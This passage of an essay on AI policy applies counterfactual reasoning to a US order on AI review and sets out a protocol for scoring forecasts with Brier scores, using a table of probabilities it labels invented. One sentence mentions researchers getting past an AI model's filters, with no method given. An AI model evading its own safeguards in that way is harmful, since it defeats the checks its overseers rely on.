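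Even the narrower claim requires several things to be true. If there is an 80 percent chance that the deputy would have let the order drop, and a 70 percent chance that Bessent and Cairncross would then have failed to revive it, the chance of no order by 2 June is 56 percent. These numbers are guesses, but they show how quickly confidence falls as the story gets longer. Lebow gives an extreme example in which Mozart lives to 65 and his later music prevents both world wars. If each of the five steps in that story had an even chance, the whole story would have a 3 percent chance.

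The claim gets weaker still if we extend the deadline. Levy (2015), who expanded Tetlock and Belkin's list, warns in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that later events can return history to its original course. After the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965, the United States escalated the war in Vietnam. The presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. In June 2026, nine days after Trump signed the order, Amazon's researchers got past Fable's filters. If officials had still lacked a review system, this would have given them a new reason to create one. If there is an even chance that they would have done so by the end of the month, the chance of no order by then falls to 28 percent. Wiles therefore probably had more effect on when the order was signed than on whether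 it was signed at all.

Lebow objects that Tetlock and Belkin's standards are too strict, because political science has no established laws from which to derive a counterfactual. Levy partly agrees and would accept consistency with the available evidence. Their objection is reasonable for AI policy, where the relevant theories conflict and the statistics don't exist. Projectability is the most useful standard here because it turns an argument about the past into a forecast. If proposals for AI oversight do as well under Miller as they did under Wiles, the claim about Wiles will look weaker. But Miller took over six days after Republicans lost Congress, so the effects of the two changes will be hard to separate.

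The wording of a counterfactual question can also affect the answer. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign-policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. The two answers should logically match, but the experts gave chance a larger role when they considered the violent endings. An analyst can guard against this by asking both questions and explaining any difference between the answers.

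Experts' judgement of near misses also depends on which theory they want to protect. Tetlock (1998) found that they rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their view of the past, but accepted them when a forecast had failed and the claims let them say they had almost been right. People who hold few-player models are probably prone to the same bias, as are people who think that individuals hardly matter.

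### A protocol for testing the models

Analysts who write their forecasts before a decision have much less freedom to adjust the players' aims to fit the outcome. Each forecast needs a probability, a deadline and a source for checking the result. "Will the White House publish the task force's recommendations by 1 March 2027?" is precise enough to score, while "Will Miller weaken AI oversight?" is too vague.

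A test of the few-player model also needs to compare its forecasts with those of models that leave out who the individuals are. One such model could use only structural facts, such as the technology, the balance of power in Congress and how often similar proposals have succeeded. Another could add the offices and their legal powers, but assume that anyone in the same office would act the same way. If adding the offices improves the forecasts, that supports the weak claim that a few people make the decisions. The strong claim, that different people in those offices would decide differently, is supported only if the forecasts improve further when the model includes who holds each office.

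The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Question | Structure only | With offices | With named people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task force publicly recommend a new federal AI regulator by 1 March 2027? | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Will Congress send Trump a bill requiring tests of frontier models by 30 June 2027? | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| If it does, will he sign it? | 70% | 55% | 40% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If Trump signs the bill, the three models score 0.09, 0.20 and 0.36 on the last question. If he vetoes it, they score 0.49, 0.30 and 0.16. The second question can't show which model is more accurate because all three forecasts are the same, so analysts should look for questions on which the forecasts differ.

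One good score is only weak evidence that the model with names predicts better. If its scores are better by 0.03 on average, and the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, an analyst would need about 180 independent questions before the advantage was twice its standard error. AI policy doesn't produce that many major decisions in a year, and three questions about one bill are not independent. To get enough questions, several analysts could pool their forecasts over a few years and include routine decisions, which would also reduce the bias toward dramatic ones.

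Analysts should keep a dated log of every player who joins, leaves or publicly changes position. After Wiles resigned, a model from October would have needed a second forecast in November with Miller in her place. Both forecasts should count, because they test the model before and after anyone knows who will be in office. If analysts threw out the October forecast because Wiles had left, they could excuse almost any failure the same way.
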